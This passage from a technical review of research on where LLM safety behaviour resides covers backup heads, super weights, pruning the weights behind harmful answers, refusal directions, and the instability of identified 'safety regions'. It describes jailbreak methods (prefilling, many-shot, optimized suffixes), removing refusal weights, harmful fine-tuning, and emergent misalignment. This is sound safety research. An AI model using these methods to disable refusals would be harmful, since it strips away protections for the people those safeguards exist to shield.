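|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| A | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 |
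| A and D | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Single removals make C look twice as important as A, although A supplies three times as much of the score, and make B look as useless as D. Only the joint removals show that A and B together provide most of the score. An experimenter who deleted A to remove the ability would find most of it still there, and one who protected only A would overlook B.

Erasure can give the same result for A without any backup. Suppose instead that A adds 3, B responds to A by subtracting 2.5, and C still adds 1. The intact score is then 1.5, and removing A lowers it to 1, again by 0.5. Removing B as well leaves the score at 1, because B adds nothing once A is gone. In this network, 0.5 correctly measures how much the model loses without A. Ablation understates A's direct contribution in both networks, but only the network with a backup has a second route to the answer.

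Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each part in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup such as B from an irrelevant part such as D. Their method removes the main heads first, then measures how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. In the table, the effect of removing B grows from 0 to 2.5, while D's stays at 0.

They tested this on GPT-2 small by ranking the 141 remaining heads. A score of 1 means that all eight known backups rank above every other head, and 0.5 is chance level. Their method scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The score fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups were specific to the name movers. The margin also fell sharply when they held the heads their method had selected at their normal outputs, which kept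 those heads from responding to the damage.

The method needs a good list of main parts to start with, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 487,344 groups of three.

### Super weights

Some weights have no effective backup. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write. Doing so can raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. According to Apple, where the researchers worked, Llama-7B has one such "super weight". Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did only slight damage.

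Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published. The accuracies are for four-option multiple-choice science questions, so guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
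| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44, infinite | 80.8%, 25.1% |

They removed the two largest weights in five other models and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that super weights are not universal, but the evidence is weak because Yu and colleagues had found super weights by looking for the extremely large activations they cause, and a weight's size alone is a poor guide to whether it causes such activations.

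Super weights are consistent with the finding that models can lose a third or more of their weights, because pruning usually removes the smallest weights and super weights are unusually large. Removing half of the weights at random would be much riskier, since it would remove any given super weight half of the time.

Apple explains that a super weight produces a very large activation that passes through the later layers whatever the prompt is, and that this makes common words such as "the" less likely. Without it, the model produces those words in place of meaningful ones. Like the neurons in Yavuz's test on capital cities, the weight therefore supplies a constant signal the network needs, rather than storing the ability to write. Removing a super weight would presumably also stop a model from refusing harmful requests, but only because the model could no longer write a coherent answer.

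Training experiments gave further evidence that weights critical to an ability are not necessarily good ones to train to change that ability. Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights they had classed as super weights in OLMo-1B, and the model's accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.30%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.18%, though they ran this comparison only once.

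Models also differ in how much they depend on a few parts. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026), which covers 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters, reports that disabling only 3 to 10 neurons completely destroys language ability. By contrast, in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for super weights in several mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks. All but one still wrote coherently after he removed the candidates. The exception was Qwen3-MoE, which had three critical weights, in the same three subnetworks that earlier researchers had found indispensable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the indispensable subnetworks were the same in the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one Qwen3 model,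 so fine-tuning had not moved them.

### Redundancy differs between behaviours

Even within one model, the number of spare weights depends on the task. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) looked for the smallest subnetworks that could match full BERT after fine-tuning. For recognising duplicate questions, the researchers could remove 90% of the weights, and the subnetwork scored 90.0 compared with 90.2 for the full model. For answering questions about a passage, they could remove only 40%, and the subnetwork scored 87.7 compared with 88.1 for the full model.

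Backups also vary between abilities. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent the difference between living and non-living things. After removing the circuit they had found, the researchers searched the rest of each model for another one. The new circuits had almost none of the original ability, so there was no sign of a compact backup like the one for copying names. The researchers acknowledge that a backup spread over many more connections could still exist.

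A model's redundancy on one behaviour is therefore poor evidence about its redundancy on another, including refusal. The study of vision-language models gives some reason to expect backups for refusal, since repeated searches found safety neurons that the dominant ones had masked. To count the backups in a particular model, researchers would have to remove the weights thought to produce refusal and then measure the remaining weights again, using harmful requests rather than general text.

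## Removing weights to find the mechanism of harmful responses

A safety-trained model gives a harmful answer only if it fails to refuse and is able to write the answer. The ability to refuse and the ability to write the answer could depend on different weights. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that help a model write harmful answers, set them to zero and tested what the model could still do. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 chat models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

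### Choosing the weights

The researchers took 412 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and generated answers with a version of each model that no longer refused. The loss on such an answer is low if the model considers the answer likely. Each weight then gets a score:

score = weight × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

If a weight is 2 and the slope is −0.3, the score is −0.6, and zeroing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.6. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce the harmful answer, and a positive score marks one that suppresses it. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, which is often false, so the scores only identify candidate weights, and removing those weights provides the evidence.

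*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had used the absolute value of the same score to study refusal. With absolute values, a weight that scores −0.6 on one answer and 0.6 on another averages 0.6 instead of zero.

Many weights that help produce harmful answers also help produce harmless ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore scored every weight again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and did not remove the weights with the largest scores.

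| Weight × slope | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on harmless answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × (−0.3) | −0.6 | 0.01 | Remove |
| 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.01 | Keep, because it suppresses harmful answers |
| 1 × (−0.5) | −0.5 | 0.7 | Keep, because harmless answers need it |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers selected the 0.001% of weights with the most negative scores as candidates for removal, but kept any that were also among the 0.01% most important for harmless answers. They report removing about 0.0005% of a model's weights, which would be about 40,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

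### What rescaling and rotation do to the score

Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this score. If we triple the weight in the first row of the table and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by three, the weight becomes 6 and the slope becomes −0.1, so their product is still −0.6. Rescaling can change other rankings. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that it can put ReLU neurons in almost any order when they are ranked by how much their activations vary. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) reports that random rescaling before pruning by weight size greatly reduced an image classifier's accuracy. It also classes loss-based scores as unaffected by rescaling in theory but not in practice, although a score of this type was stable in Kim's tests.

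Mixing coordinates does change the score, as it did for the value weight of 5 in the tiny attention head, and the change can be misleading when the score keeps its sign. If the loss falls by 1 whenever the output rises by 1, that weight scores 0 in one version of the head, where it looks irrelevant, and 5 in the other, where it seems to suppress harmful answers. The scores of the two value weights add up to −2 in both versions.

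Mixing can also occur outside attention heads. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a symmetry that rotates the whole residual stream. The weights that write to the stream apply the rotation and the weights that read from it undo it, so the model's function stays the same. This works in models that normalise the stream without first subtracting its mean, such as Llama and Qwen. The rotation also changes individual weights in feed-forward layers. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) can become one with incoming weights (5, 0). To switch off that neuron by zeroing its incoming weights, we would have to remove two weights in the original model but only one in the rotated model.

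The number of weights behind a behaviour therefore depends partly on the coordinates. To improve compression, *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for rotations that concentrate importance in fewer weights. It uses a different importance score, and the rotations do not change the total score in each layer. In one test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, pruning half the weights raised perplexity by 8.1 points without the rotations and by 3.4 with them. The paper did not study harmful answers, but the figure of 0.0005% was likewise measured in particular coordinates, the ones training produced for these models. A rotated copy that behaves identically might need fewer removals or many more.

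### How much harmful ability the models lost

Orgad and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier. An answer scores high only if it complies with the request and gives specific, relevant information. Because the models would otherwise refuse most requests, the researchers used jailbreaks such as prefilling, which supplies the first words of the model's answer.

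With prefilling, the removal lowered the harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 in the Llama model and from 0.17 to zero in the smaller Qwen model. It also slightly reduced ordinary abilities. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen, and average accuracy on a set of standard language tests fell by four or five points. Some of the published answers from the pruned models, such as a single letter repeated over and over, are more breakdowns than safe replies.

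A stricter test combined prefilling with disabled refusals, so that a pruned model could not do well just by refusing more. The table gives the largest drop in harmfulness the researchers achieved while losing at most 5 or 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy. The last three rows show successive training stages of one model, OLMo-3-7B.

| Model | Score before removal | Fall, losing at most 5 points | Fall, losing at most 10 points |
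|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 12.2% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, preference optimization | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of pruning, because the researchers picked the best amount of pruning for each limit and tested on held-out AdvBench requests, which resemble the ones used to choose the weights. On HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, the same combination of attacks still produced harmfulness scores of 0.35 for the pruned Llama model, 0.13 for the smaller pruned Qwen model and 0.46 for the larger one. The intact Llama model scored about 0.67, so pruning roughly halved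 its score.

The effect was larger against most single jailbreaks. When the researchers translated the requests into nine languages and added a well-known role-playing instruction, removing the weights cut harmfulness by more than 99% in all three models. Appending an automatically optimized string of characters to each request raised the intact Llama model's harmfulness score to 0.28 but left the pruned model's score at 0.002.

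### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

The requests covered different harms, from malware to hate speech, and each might have depended on different weights. To test this, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one type of harm and tested the pruned model on another, leaving out requests that belonged to both. The effect transferred between all the pairs they tried. For example, pruning weights chosen from answers about malware also affected answers to requests for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism because it comes from the models' behavior and not only from overlap between the lists of weights.

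It is less clear what the harm types share. It could be something like a representation of harmfulness, or something shallower, such as the step of continuing an answer that the model has learned to refuse. The pruned models' behaviour on harmless financial questions fits the shallower reading fairly well. The Llama model refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. The Qwen models usually still answered, but 73.0% of the smaller model's replies and 45.9% of the larger model's contained an apology. Standard benchmarks had not revealed these changes. Orgad and colleagues take them as a sign that the removed weights are closely tied to topics that models have learned to refuse.

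### When the separation appears in training

The OLMo-3 developers released their model at several stages of training, so researchers can see when harmful answers become separable from the rest. With prefilling alone and accuracy loss limited to 5 points, the largest fall in harmfulness was 37.1% after initial pre-training, 46.4% after a further round, and 70.4% after training on long texts. It rose to 82.4% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, 98.0% after preference optimization, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers, and 99.1% after reinforcement learning.

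Much of the reduction in harmfulness up to supervised fine-tuning came from extra refusals. At that stage, removing the weights raised the refusal rate from 46% to 96%. With refusals disabled, the reduction in harmfulness shrank to 38.5%, compared with 83.1% after preference optimization. Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first teaches the model to refuse and later concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a compact set of weights. They note that only a controlled training experiment could show whether preference optimization itself is the cause.

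The size of the jump also depends on the limit on accuracy loss. In the researchers' second version of the analysis, a model may lose 10% of its original accuracy, which for these models is about 4.5 percentage points instead of 5. The falls are then 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 36.6% after preference optimization and 29.3% after reinforcement learning, so the difference nearly disappears. With a 20% limit, the difference is large again, and the falls are 40.2%, 94.0% and 95.6% respectively. A late change in the model seems real, but it shows clearly only when the model is allowed to lose a noticeable amount of accuracy.

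Comparisons between models mostly support the same conclusion. Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers gave it no explicit safety training, shows little separation between harmful answers and general ability. The pre-trained Llama model shows much less than its safety-trained counterpart. Under prefilling, harmful answers fall by 47.5% in the pre-trained model and 92.2% in the safety-trained one. But in the pre-trained Qwen models, they already fall by about 93%. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training data included examples of refusal, since these models refuse many requests without any safety training. In the smaller Qwen chat models, the researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with a significant loss of general ability.

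### Controls

To test whether the choice of weights mattered, Orgad and colleagues also removed random sets with the same number of weights in each part of the model and the same distribution of weight sizes. Removing these changed neither harmfulness nor ordinary performance.

They also kept the chosen weights and removed the next ones in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness less than removing the chosen weights did, and the difference was larger under stronger attacks and in the larger models. In the Llama model, removing the next-ranked weights also did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative about which weights matter. But under prefilling alone, removing either set had similar effects, even though the two sets share no weights. This is evidence against the chosen set being unique, much like Yavuz's pairs of neuron subsets, and it suggests that the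 mechanism doesn't end abruptly at the 0.0005% cutoff.

In another control, Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge the same way, using weights chosen from answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Factual accuracy and harmful ability declined together in all three models, so the method can't isolate every ability. But factual knowledge is hard to separate from harmful ability, because a useful answer about poisons requires facts. A fairer comparison would be with another narrow kind of writing, such as legal advice or recipes. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may be separable.

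All of these experiments remove weights, so they test whether those weights are necessary for harmful responses. Testing whether they are sufficient would require copying them into a model that cannot write harmful answers and checking whether it gains the ability. Zong and colleagues ran this kind of test for refusal, using whole MLPs. Such a small set of weights would almost certainly not be sufficient on its own, because writing about malware also requires grammar and programming knowledge, and the selection rule is designed to exclude the weights that supply those.

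### Writing harmful answers and refusing to

Neurologists infer that two abilities rely on different parts of the brain if one injury impairs only the first and another injury only the second. They call this pattern a double dissociation. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between harmful answers and refusal. They removed refusal in two ways, so the rows for that removal give ranges.

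| Model | Weights removed | Harmfulness score | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0.55 | 85% |
| | For harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% |
| | For refusal | 0.73 to 0.78 | 6 to 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 0.17 | 100% |
| | For harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% |
| | For refusal | 0.64 to 0.78 | 4 to 19% |

The harmfulness scores use prefilling, except in the rows for refusal, where the models complied without it. The pattern is clear in both models, and it also explains why jailbreaks work so well on models that safety training has changed deeply. These models still have the ability to produce harmful responses, so a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal.

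The researchers also claim that pruned models can still recognise harmful requests and explain why they are harmful, but this holds only with qualifications. Without prefilling, the pruned models refused almost every request for an explanation, whereas the intact Qwen model refused 1% of them. With prefilling, the quality of the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. The pruned Llama model still flagged every harmful request, but it also flagged 32% of the harmless ones, up from 2%.

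Removing the refusal weights also had side effects. In one version of the experiment, the Qwen model described a request about pirating software as harmful because "pirate software" is ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. The lists of weights for the different abilities overlap little, with an IoU below 0.033 for every pair. Evidently, this doesn't guarantee that the abilities are independent, since one ability may rely on weights that rank low on its own list.

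### Few weights, but not in one place

Refusal and harmful answers also differ in how they spread across layers. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights they had already selected for each, but only within a run of consecutive layers, and looked for the shortest run that matched the effect of removing them all. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the model's depth. For harmful answers, neither the first half nor the second half of any model was enough. A different run of 16 of Llama's 32 layers did match the full removal, but the best run of eight only lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, no run covering half the layers worked.

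So a mechanism can make up a tiny share of the weights and still be spread across the network. To monitor or protect it, a researcher would have to watch most of the network's layers.

Earlier work had described refusal as concentrated. Wei and colleagues attributed the safety of Llama 2 chat models to about 3% of their weights, but found that limiting how much those weights could change gave little protection against fine-tuning. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations mediates refusal.

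Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched activation space for cones in which every direction controls refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Five is very few compared with the thousands of dimensions in activation space, but a cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so a direction that works is not the only one.

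*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories and computed a direction for each. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The researchers explain this by suggesting that all refusals share a core of features, while features specific to each category mainly shape the style of the refusal. The single direction therefore summarizes what the categories have in common well, but it is a poor guide to how many components an intervention would have to remove.

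The mechanism for recognising harm may also be separate from those for refusing requests and writing harmful answers. *Minionese* also describes work by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This agrees with the weight-removal results, where models without their refusal weights mostly kept enough knowledge to write harmful answers but explained the harm badly.

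### How easily the harmful answers return

A prompt alone can sometimes bring the ability back. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With no examples, the pruned Llama model scored 0.001 on a set of 400 requests. With 16 examples it scored 0.245, slightly above the intact model's 0.218. With 256 examples it scored 0.239, compared with 0.425 for the intact model. The removed weights were therefore not strictly necessary for harmful answers in this model. Neither pruned Qwen model scored above 0.05 with any number of examples.

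Further training also restores part of the ability, even when the training data are harmless. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, and then asked them the HEx-PHI questions without a jailbreak. The scores before fine-tuning come from their translation experiments, which included the same questions in English.

| Model | Intact: before, after | Pruned: before, after |
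|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026, 0.300 | 0.004, 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088, 0.204 | 0.011, 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095, 0.224 | 0.013, 0.153 |

The removal protected the Llama model well. In the largest model, harmfulness rose about as much after the removal as without it, so the final score was lower mostly because the starting score was lower.

Deliberate retraining is a harder test, and the pruned models recovered much of their StrongREJECT score after fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples. In five published pairs of answers, the pruned models scored between 0.47 and 0.81 and the intact models between 0.36 and 0.95. But StrongREJECT is unreliable here. When the models were asked for a poem about the positive aspects of genocide, the intact model's poem praised genocide and scored 0.36, while the pruned model's poem condemned it and scored 0.47. Orgad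 and colleagues therefore asked another language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to a malicious person. The median was 9 for all three intact models. The pruned models' ratings were lower, often because their answers had the right format but no usable content. The recovery is therefore real but incomplete. Such recovery would be expected if pruning disrupts the writing of harmful answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the remaining weights.

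### A separate set for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. A model trained to give bad medical advice, for instance, may start recommending scams to someone who asks how to make money quickly. Orgad and colleagues propose that this happens because different harmful behaviours share weights, so training that changes the weights for one changes them for all.

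They tested the idea with three kinds of training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. For each, they used the same score to choose weights, removed them, fine-tuned the pruned model on the harmful data and asked it open-ended questions on other subjects. Removing the weights substantially reduced misbehaviour outside the training topic. In most cases it worked about as well when they had chosen the weights using one of the other two topics. Removing random weights of the same sizes had no such effect. Removing the chosen weights occasionally harmed other abilities. For example, the smaller Qwen model became significantly worse at coding when the weights came from the sports data.

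Removing the weights for harmful answers instead reduced emergent misalignment only in some cases, and by much less. So the "unified mechanism" of the paper's title covers many kinds of harmful *request*, but bad advice given in reply to innocent questions seems to depend largely on other weights. Removing only the weights for harmful answers would leave most of this problem in place.

The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. On 1,000 questions from the training topic, they gave bad advice roughly as strongly as the intact models did after the same fine-tuning. The removed weights, as they stood before fine-tuning, affected how far the behaviour spread but were not needed to learn it.

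## Whether different datasets point to the same safety weights

When Orgad and colleagues removed weights they had selected using one type of harm, the model also gave fewer harmful answers of other types, which suggests a shared mechanism. But someone who wants to protect a model's refusals needs a list of weights that doesn't depend on which harmful requests were used to find it. Li and colleagues call this independence convergent identifiability, and they tested whether existing methods achieve it.

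### Four methods and ten datasets

The four methods look for different kinds of safety region. Wei and colleagues score individual weights in two ways. SNIP estimates how much the loss on a refusal would change without the weight, and Wanda estimates how much the layer's output would change. With either score, they keep the top few percent of each weight matrix. SafeNeuron measures how much a model's internal representation of a harmful request changes without a given neuron, and keeps the neurons that rank near the top across all the requests. NLSR trains a LoRA update to make the model safer, simplifies it, and keeps the largest 20% of the numbers in its two matrices. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

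Li and colleagues ran each of the first three methods on ten datasets of 128 to 2,000 examples, each covering many kinds of harm. One dataset came from the method's original paper, and the other nine came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers. They used each dataset to find a safety region, then calculated a ten-way IoU, the number of members common to all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They then ran each method on harmless instructions, removed the resulting "utility region" from every safety region and calculated the IoU again.

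| Method | Region consists of | Models | Ten-way IoU | IoU without the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 4 | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 4 | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 4 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a LoRA update | 3 | 0.01, 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.001, 0.08 and 0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Consecutive layers | 4 | No region found | No region found |

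The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cutoffs. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, SNIP's IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find dataset-specific patterns, and that a well-defined safety region may not exist or current methods may be unable to find it.

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first gave consistent results across datasets. The first stage measures how similar a model's activations are within pairs of harmless requests and within pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. Both kinds of pair are equally similar in the early layers, but their similarity levels diverge in the middle layers and then stay apart. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with all ten datasets.

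The second stage is meant to find where the safety layers end. It multiplies the weights in a run of layers by a constant, extends the run one layer at a time, and counts how many harmless but alarming questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. When the constant is above 1, refusals should peak when the run ends at the last safety layer. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published counts, perhaps because they did not have the original code for detecting refusals. But their own GPT-4 judge agreed closely with a human rater, and the peaks it found moved when they changed the questions. For Llama 2, peaks appeared at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. The middle layers seem to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but this method doesn't give them a stable boundary.

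### How much overlap to expect

Li and colleagues treat an IoU of 1 as the ideal, which is too strict for ten noisy searches. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten regions (the stable core) and 20 appear in no other. The regions contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 distinct weights, so the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. That is near the bottom of SNIP's range, even though any two regions share 80% of their weights. Regions of the same size could also have an IoU of 0.29 with a stable core of only about 31 weights, if each of the other weights were missing from just one region. A ten-way IoU therefore doesn't reliably show how large the stable core is.

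Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. If ten searches each picked 1% of the weights at random, the expected fraction of weights picked by all ten would be 10⁻²⁰, and about 9.6% would be picked by at least one, giving an IoU of around 10⁻¹⁹. If each search picked 20%, as in NLSR, the IoU would be about one in ten million, so even NLSR's 0.01 is far above chance.

Comparing the overlap with that of randomly chosen weights is too weak a test, because scores can agree for reasons unrelated to safety. Wanda multiplies the size of a weight by the typical size of its input. A weight of 5 whose typical input is 1 on one dataset and 2 on another scores 5 and 10. A weight of 0.05 would need a typical input of 100 to match the lower score. The large weight will probably rank high on both datasets, whatever the text is about. SNIP's score also includes the size of the weight, but it depends on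 the gradient too, which may be why its regions overlap less.

The results for utility regions fit this explanation. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the 1% of weights that scored highest on harmless instructions cut the IoU of the top-1% safety regions from 0.57 to 0.31 with Wanda, and from 0.29 to 0.20 with SNIP. Li and colleagues interpret these drops as a sign that safety and utility are entangled, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. They may be right, but the IoU would also drop if large weights scored high on any text. A better baseline would be the IoU of ten regions chosen from ten *harmless* subjects. If Wanda's IoU on these were also around 0.6, its overlap on harmful requests would not be evidence of a safety region.

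### Different data or an unstable search

The IoU can only fall or stay level as datasets are added, so Li and colleagues checked whether it levelled off. They used SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the utility neurons removed. Adding the tenth dataset lowered the IoU by only 3.3% when that dataset was one of the nine PKU samples, but by 23.7% when they reversed the order and added the original paper's dataset last. They conclude that the overlap does not converge.

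The final IoU is 0.19 regardless of the order, so the nine PKU samples alone must have an IoU of about 0.25. By the researchers' own measure, the questions in these samples are nearly identical in overall meaning. Drawing repeatedly from one source therefore lowers the IoU from 1 to about 0.25, and adding a different source lowers it only to 0.19. The source does matter, since the original dataset's region overlapped less with every other region than those regions did with one another. But most of the disagreement here is between samples of the same kind of data, which suggests that the search itself is unstable.

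Li and colleagues also made datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For each pair of datasets, they compared similarity in meaning with the overlap between the two regions, again without utility weights. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, and 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron. The SNIP and Wanda correlations come from only five datasets (ten pairs), and SNIP's correlation on Llama-2-7B-Chat was not statistically significant. SafeNeuron had 12 datasets (66 pairs), but even a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. So the kind of harm probably affects which weights SNIP and Wanda select, and has little effect on which neurons SafeNeuron selects.

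NLSR's low overlap could also come from how LoRA represents updates. Different pairs of LoRA matrices can produce the same update, so even if two updates are identical, the largest numbers in their matrices could be in different positions, and their regions could share almost no members. The IoU of 0.01 for Mistral is therefore weak evidence that the updates themselves differ.

SafeNeuron chooses neurons by the effect of removing them, but researchers can also choose them by their activations. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by the activations of that layer's feed-forward neurons. They selected the neurons that contributed most to classifying a prompt as harmful.

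These neurons are useful for recognising harmful prompts, but a probe finds only correlations, so they may not be the ones that produce refusals. Behrouzi and colleagues also trained updates for these neurons alone, which lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks on ten language models from 44.5% to 1.1%. With SN-Tune, which trains the neurons that SafeNeuron selects, the rate was 50.4%, although the two training procedures also differ in other ways. Training the probe's neurons is clearly a good way to add refusal, but as with lottery tickets, the part of a network that can learn a behaviour may not be the part that produced it before.

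### Directions instead of individual weights

Safety could also have a stable location along directions that combine many weights or neurons, which a list of individual weights or neurons would miss. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version and used a standard matrix factorisation to rank the directions of this change by size. Several proposed defences treat the top directions as a "safety subspace" and try to preserve safety by controlling how later training changes the weights along them.

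To test this, the researchers fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along chosen directions. If the top directions served safety alone, keeping them should preserve the effect of harmful training but not the improvement in maths. A language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised the score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the top half of the directions preserved 52% of that rise (a score of 2.61), while keeping a random half preserved 21% (2.09). The table gives these percentages for all five models, calculated from the published scores.

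| Model | Maths gain kept: top half, random half | Rise in harmfulness kept: top half, random half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52%, 43% | 56%, 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57%, 43% | 69%, 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36%, 27% | 49%, 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29%, 0% | 44%, 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60%, 50% | 52%, 21% |

The top directions preserved more of both effects than random ones did, although they contained no more of the weight change. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a strong effect, whatever its purpose. This is a convincing argument against a subspace that serves safety alone. But in four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for maths. The maths percentages are rough, because the accuracies have only two decimal places, and the harmfulness and maths scales aren't directly comparable. Still, the results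 are compatible with some directions mattering somewhat more for safety than for other things.

After training on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, removing the top directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions, but it reduced maths accuracy faster. A developer who used this filter would lose more maths ability for about the same gain in safety than one who removed random directions.

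The researchers then tested whether any directions were specific to safety by comparing the main directions of the updates from alignment, harmful and maths training. Alignment and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if there were a safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. The overlap between these two updates was never the strongest of the three in any layer of any model. Harmful updates overlapped most with maths updates, perhaps partly because both kinds of training started from the same aligned model. That shared starting point can't explain the result for models the researchers had safety-tuned themselves, where the maths and safety-tuning updates overlapped most.

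A final test compared activations on maths questions with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths questions. This is weaker evidence, because prompts can be easy to separate even when their activations span the same directions. If harmful prompts have the value 1 along some direction and harmless ones have −1, both sets lie on the same line and so overlap completely by this measure, but the sign still separates them perfectly. The result is compatible with the success of linear probes and with the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

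### Shared effects without shared weights

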